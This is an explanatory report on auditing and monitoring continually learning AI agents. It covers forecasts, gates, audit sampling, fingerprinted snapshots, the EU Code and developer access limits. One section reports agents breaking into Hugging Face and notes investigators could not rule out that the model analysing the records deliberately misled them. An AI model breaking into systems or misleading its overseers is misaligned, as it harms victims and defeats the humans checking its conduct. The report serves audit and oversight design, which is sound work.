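Pacchiardi and colleagues regard both obstacles as avoidable and suggest that developers choose learning methods that are easier to forecast. One option is a "contractive" update rule, under which differences between instances shrink when they receive the same inputs. If each session left at most 90% of a difference, at most about 12% would remain after 20 sessions. Instances with different users could still develop differently. The effect of something an instance learned only once would also shrink, to about 0.5% after 50 sessions, so developers would have to give up some of the long-term memory that makes these products useful.

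Changing the software around a model can also make it more predictable. When models repeatedly process their own output, the wording of the instructions can determine whether the results settle or keep drifting, according to *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025). In the committee experiments by Shimao and colleagues, reducing the number of earlier arguments kept in memory from 15 to 3 made differences grow more slowly in all four scenarios tested, but did not always stop the growth.

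The agent's goals also matter. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect an agent that seeks novelty to be more sensitive to small differences, but also to explore states that a sandbox would otherwise miss. An agent that tries to avoid surprises should be steadier, but could get stuck in a bad pattern.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also count their two limits on learning (gated adaptation and circuit-breakers) among these designs. In the weekly doubling example, a gate might stop an instance from learning after six weeks until someone tested it. Lin and colleagues tried a simpler gate, which accepted a new skill only if it passed checks for improvement and for harm to earlier skills. Harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, mainly because the gate accepted fewer changes rather than because it predicted their effects better. However, the agent missed a better available update 16.5% of the time.

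In *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, researchers at Aether, an AI safety group, recommend building sandboxes and monitors. They add that they haven't thought enough about whether the two obstacles can be overcome. They would prefer agents to store what they learn as readable text and let people undo updates. For agents that change their weights, they suggest keeping the original model and letting it take over whenever the adapted model's word choices have diverged too far from the original's during a task. This would limit how much learning could alter each answer, although a few words can be enough to make an exploit work.

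### Objections to the proposal

The most serious objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true, but want evidence from existing systems before anyone concludes that it is. Their position is a good reason to run experiments, but it does not yet justify relying on forecasts. They also acknowledge that developers could ignore their design advice, and they leave regulation to later work.

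Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep filters on a system's output but not rely on them alone, because they expect filters to miss new capabilities or detect them too late. They also reject repeating every test after each step, a common practice in traditional online learning, because it suits only systems that learn a known set of tasks.

Another objection is that users can already build agents that no developer tested before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is compatible with their position, since such agents also learn and need the same kind of study. A sandbox could include some common agent designs, but its results would be weak evidence about designs invented later.

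### Using forecasts to choose tests

A developer could order a test when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Let $p$ be the forecast probability that an instance is or will soon be dangerous, $s$ the test's sensitivity, $B$ the harm that detection would prevent, and $c$ the cost of the test. The test is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{c}{sB}.$$

With a $750 test, a sensitivity of 75% and $100,000 of preventable harm, the threshold is 1%, so the agent with a 30% forecast should have a test. If the preventable harm were $1 billion, the threshold would be one in a million, which is far too small for a monitor to estimate reliably. The developer would do better to spend its testing budget on the instances with the highest forecasts.

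Developers could also use forecasts to set a separate interval for each instance. Suppose a monitor estimates that an instance has a 0.2% chance of becoming dangerous within one month, 0.8% within two and 3% within three. To keep the risk below 1%, the developer needs a new result within two months. If testing takes a month, the developer should take the snapshot after one month. Instances that learn more slowly could be tested less often than the fastest one.

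For now, forecasting can guide retesting but not replace it. No published study appears to have trained a monitor on sandbox histories and checked its forecasts against deployed instances. Even with a good monitor, the developer would need real tests to confirm that an instance was dangerous and to check whether forecasts that worked in the sandbox also worked for real users. A new base model could learn differently from the same experiences, so the developer would have to recheck the monitor and perhaps rebuild it.

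As with risk-weighted samples, some of those tests should go to a random sample of the instances the monitor rates safe, because its ratings may be wrong. Even if 1,000 perfect tests on that sample found none dangerous, up to 0.3% of the instances rated safe could still be dangerous.

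## Outside auditors and their dependence on the developer

A developer can test its users' instances itself, but it profits when they pass, so regulators and the public may want an independent auditor to do it. The auditor has to ask the developer for nearly everything the test requires.

### What an auditor needs

To test a random sample of adapted instances, an auditor needs six things from the developer. The developer can refuse, delay or hand-pick any of them and still publish only true statements.

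| What the auditor needs | How the developer could weaken the test | What it could still truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| The full list of instances | Leave out dormant agents, or a product it counts separately | "The auditor sampled our active accounts" |
| The right to draw the sample | Choose "typical" instances itself, or learn the selection weeks before copying | "Every instance tested passed" |
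| Faithful snapshots | Remove whole folders as private, or send old copies | "We supplied snapshots with personal data removed" |
| A version with few safeguards | Refuse, so that refusals hide what the instance can do | "The system produced no working exploit" |
| Logs of updates to models, tools and memory | Hand over only the base model's log, or send the rest after the audit ends | "The model did not change during the audit" |
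| Permission to publish | Hold the findings back until a new model has replaced the old one | "An independent auditor examined our system" |

These problems mislead readers just as much when the developer doesn't intend them. For example, a privacy team may delete notes out of caution, or a busy engineer may send whichever copies are easiest to export.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, uses the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. For example, a company's main product may pass an audit while a riskier version made for one customer goes unexamined.

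Even a few missing copies can make an audit much less informative. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 instances at random. The developer delivers copies of 2,850 and says that technical faults prevented it from copying the other 150. All 2,850 pass. If the faults occurred at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous instances is still about 0.1%. If they did not, all 150 could be dangerous, which would be 5% of the sample and would suggest about 50,000 dangerous instances per million.

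*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Counting all 150 missing copies as failures would be harsh if the faults were real. The auditor could instead ask for a random 60 of them by another route. If all 60 passed, the rule of three would put the dangerous share of the missing copies at no more than about 5%, adding only 0.25 percentage points to the overall bound.

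Delay does more harm when the audited system keeps learning than when it is frozen. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier invented example, a snapshot that arrives two months late is half a doubling behind the deployed system. A developer that knows in advance which instances the auditor will test could also use those two months to suspend any that look suspicious.

### What the EU Code gives evaluators

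Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's chapter covers outside testing after a model's release. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question
- that version's chains of thought (its written reasoning), if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and its reasoning where available

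This duty does not apply if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk. The company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators. It can give them access through an API (a software interface), on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by releasing the model's weights.

The measure also bars companies from training models on the tests without permission and from retaliating against evaluators who follow certain rules. Companies normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The measure gives evaluators two of the six things an auditor of adapted instances needs: a version with few safeguards and a fairly strong right to publish.

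Measure 3.5 does not clearly give outside auditors access to users' adapted states. The chapter's glossary allows for many versions of one model, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes or with access to different tools. An instance with its own changed weights or new tools might therefore count as a version. Stored memory is not among the examples, although the list is open-ended. But the measure covers only versions "made available on the market", a phrase that fits poorly with an assistant that one person has taught and nobody else can use.

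Evaluators have a better argument under Appendix 3.2, which sets standards for the model evaluations in a full risk assessment. These evaluations must match the expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. If most users' assistants have six months of notes, an evaluator could reasonably ask for a test version with similar notes. However, testing that version would not show what any real user's assistant had learned.

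Privacy rules make real instances harder to get. The protection from retaliation does not cover evaluators who intentionally access confidential user data in breach of EU law. An evaluator would therefore need a lawful basis, such as the user's consent, before opening a snapshot.

Access has often been shorter than the Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

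### Anthropic's external reviews

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's current policy provides for outside review of the company's Risk Reports. It requires a full review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, and the published version omits so much that readers could not judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

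A model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks but fell below the research threshold would not meet the first condition. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The second condition applies if any one of the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body separate from the board) thinks it does. The Trust can also request a review at other times, though that review may be private.

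The terms are fairly generous to reviewers once a review begins. They see the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company's conduct as long as they do not disclose confidential information. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

But in its policy, Anthropic promises outside reviewers a report and some answers to questions, not lists of instances, snapshots or a model to test. The reviewers could point out that the company had tested no adapted instances, but they could not test any themselves. Anthropic calls the process an experiment and says it is working toward making comprehensive public review a regular practice.

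### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A developer's selection of records can mislead outsiders even when both sides cooperate, as an investigation in August 2026 shows. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, study the records at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

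OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and it agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned remedies would help. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said its own researchers could not use either.

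METR's visit was meant to last two days. By the end of a second visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether the set was complete, METR randomly sampled 100 messages between the agents and tried to find each message's author among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six, then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

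OpenAI invited the investigators back a third time and gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search, including some they already had. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and nearly all the others to a likely author. METR concluded that the agents in its final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

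OpenAI's first search was a sensible way to find the intrusion, but it missed most of the activity, which could have happened without anyone hiding anything. The investigators discovered this by comparing a second set of records with the first. They had no right to make the later visits, however, and if OpenAI had not invited them back, their report would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

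With the fuller records, METR could establish roughly how many agents took part, the order of the main events and the reasons the agents gave in their written reasoning. It could not determine how the behaviour arose in training, or completely rule out that somebody or something had altered the records before METR received them.

METR also depended on OpenAI for the analysis. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free computing for this. METR found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

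OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by the conclusions.

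The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR had asked for shortly before: investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators interviewed nine researchers and eventually got nearly complete transcripts, but they could not run the main model or study its training.

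In a LessWrong discussion of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating plane crashes, secured by law if necessary.

METR had broader access in its planned work for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is a more promising way to study misalignment than assessing one model at its release. Such assessments could include a sample of users' instances, but the pilot described in the *Frontier Risk Report* concerned agents that the companies used internally.

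### Levels of access and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost figures are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor still has to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
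| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The sampled parts are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

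The proposal treats AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

Auditors at AAL-2 check that the model they test is the one the company has deployed, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs. This check would detect a substituted base model but not a missing memory folder, because instances with different notes can run on the same model. At AAL-3, a certificate automatically lapses after a material change. A learning instance changes constantly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

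Charnock and colleagues rank access by how far evaluators can see into a model. At their first level, evaluators can only ask questions and read the answers. At the second, they also get some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. At the third, they can examine the whole network and retrain it.

Deeper access to a model helps evaluators bring out hidden capabilities, but it does not replace access to a wide range of adapted instances. If one user's notes contain an exploit, an auditor could find it with those notes and an ordinary API, but not with complete access to the base model alone.

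### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for some of their limits on auditors' access. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to defeat its safeguards, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues add that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its architecture, which are trade secrets. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising auditors also takes staff time, which may be scarce.

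The private data in snapshots adds a further risk, and contracts, privacy law and export controls can also restrict what a company shares.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside testing only "where appropriate". Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes such testing as a way to confirm or complement the work of a company's internal teams. This wording largely leaves companies to decide when outside testing is appropriate.

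Other industries have ways to reduce these risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals without copying its weights. They think such measures can probably deal with most of the problem.

The developers' reasons also do not apply equally to all six things an auditor needs. They are strong for snapshots and for versions with few safeguards, but a company reveals no secrets by letting an auditor choose random numbers or publish how many of the requested copies never arrived.

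### Sampling from a list fixed in advance

An auditor can draw a sample without seeing the whole list or letting the developer change it afterwards. The procedure uses a digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes.

1. The developer saves the state of every instance at about the same time, gives each a random label and computes a fingerprint of the label and state together.
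2. It combines all the fingerprints into one code, and sends the auditor that code and the number of instances.
3. The two sides then generate random numbers that neither can control alone, and these decide which instances the auditor will test.
4. The developer hands over those copies, and the auditor checks each one against the code.

The usual way to combine the fingerprints is a Merkle tree, which joins them in pairs and repeats this with the results until one code remains. To check one entry in a list of a million, the auditor needs only about 20 other codes, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. The other instances stay private. The developer has to keep all the saved states until the draw, but the draw can follow within minutes.

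This prevents the developer from swapping or editing instances once it knows the sample. It does not prevent the developer from leaving instances off the list in the first place. To discourage that, the developer could let users check that their own instances are included. If it omits $k$ instances and each owner has a probability $u$ of checking, the chance that at least one notices is

$$1-(1-u)^k.$$

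If 1% of owners check, they would almost certainly discover the omission of 1,000 instances, but they would discover the omission of 10 only about 10% of the time. The owner of a cultivated instance would not want to complain. User checks can therefore expose the omission of a whole product, but not the removal of a few suspicious accounts.

### Proof that a copy is faithful

The fingerprint proves that nobody changed a copy after the list was fixed, but the developer could have filtered the state before computing the fingerprint. The auditor can detect this filtering only if it already knows the contents of some instances.

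The auditor could open 60 ordinary accounts, use them for several months and keep its own record of what each had learned. If all 60 appeared on the list with complete copies, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar accounts that were missing or incomplete would be about 5%. The check works only if the developer cannot tell which accounts belong to the auditor.

Volunteers can help by giving the auditor an export of their assistant's memory to compare with the developer's snapshot. Exports can be incomplete and volunteers are not a random sample, but a note that appears in the export and not in the snapshot is clear evidence that the snapshot is incomplete. If the developer refuses to supply instances, the auditor can test donated ones instead. The auditor would still need access to the developer's model and scaffold, or would have to load the notes into an ordinary account and accept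 a less exact copy.

Attestation would give auditors stronger proof. It is a feature of some chips, which can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly what they loaded. If the servers that run users' agents signed such statements, an auditor could check that the test machine had loaded the same files as the live instance.

During the test, the sealed area could also hide the weights and the user's notes from the auditor, and the test questions from the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this kind of evaluation on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in live use. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

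More simply, auditors can work on locked-down machines inside the developer's systems. This protects trade secrets and users' data, but the developer runs the machines and may see the test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends test environments that also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

### Employees who report problems

An employee may know about an omission that no sample would reveal, such as a product the company left off the list. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. It promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version misled readers. Its agreements with staff must not stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

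*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests going further and paying bounties to whistleblowers. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter asked the EU's AI Office to set up a dedicated channel that accepts anonymous reports. But employees can report only what they know, and a bug that makes the copying software skip a folder may go unnoticed.

### When tenants have to agree

For business products, the auditor needs the tenant's agreement as well as the developer's. The tenant may have let its agents store client records, unpublished designs or notes about flaws in its own software, and it has little to gain from showing them to an outsider. Some tenants also run the model where the developer cannot access it. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions custom weights that developers have transferred to customers' data centres, and versions for companies or government agencies that may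 have different safeguards.

The developer and the tenant can each cite the other as a reason to refuse an auditor access. The developer may truthfully say that its contract forbids it to share the tenant's data, though it probably wrote the contract. The tenant may say that it cannot release the developer's confidential software.

Suppose an auditor draws 100 tenants at random and 60 agree to take part. Tests of those tenants' instances show nothing about the other 40. If the developer sends the invitations and replaces each tenant that refuses with one that agrees, it can report that all 100 took part without disclosing how many refused. The auditor should therefore send the invitations itself and publish the number of refusals, perhaps by industry.

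A developer could also put consent to audits in its standard contract. To avoid driving away customers with sensitive data, it might require this only of tenants that want the riskiest tools, such as those for attacking networks. The tests could run inside the tenant's cloud and release only the scores. The auditor would then need proof that neither the developer nor the tenant had altered the copy being tested. A tenant that had deliberately trained its agents for attacks would have the strongest reason to alter it.

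### Who pays and who can publish

An auditor that depends on a company for money may hesitate to criticise it. *Frontier AI Auditing* says payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because auditors may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its concern about discouraging other companies suggests that access can create the same pressure as money.

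Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Auditors would then depend less on any one company, but they would still rely on the industry, and the fund could not give them access to anyone's instances.

Publishing the terms of access would help readers judge an audit, no matter who paid for it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible by default, including enough for others to judge the limits of their work. For adapted instances, the most useful disclosures would be who compiled the list of copies, who drew the sample and how many copies were missing.

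### Leverage from the law

An auditor who works at the developer's invitation can respond to poor access only by complaining or leaving. Auditors have more bargaining power when the law requires audits, because the developer then needs someone to complete one. Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, is the first US state law to do so, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. But requiring an audit doesn't necessarily give the auditor the right to sample users' instances, and a developer that can choose its auditor may prefer one that doesn't ask to.

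The EU's AI Office has more direct leverage. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means. The company cannot choose the experts, and it risks a fine if it fails to give access. But these powers concern the model, and it is unclear whether that includes a user's stored memory. Evaluators face the same uncertainty under Measure 3.5.

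The Code also gives the AI Office information that the public may never see. Signatories' Model Reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and signatories must provide a sufficiently large number of further samples if the AI Office asks. They must also describe the access that outside evaluators received in the full risk assessment, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. An evaluator who requested 3,000 snapshots and received 2,850 could report the shortfall to the AI Office even if the developer kept the figure out of the published findings.
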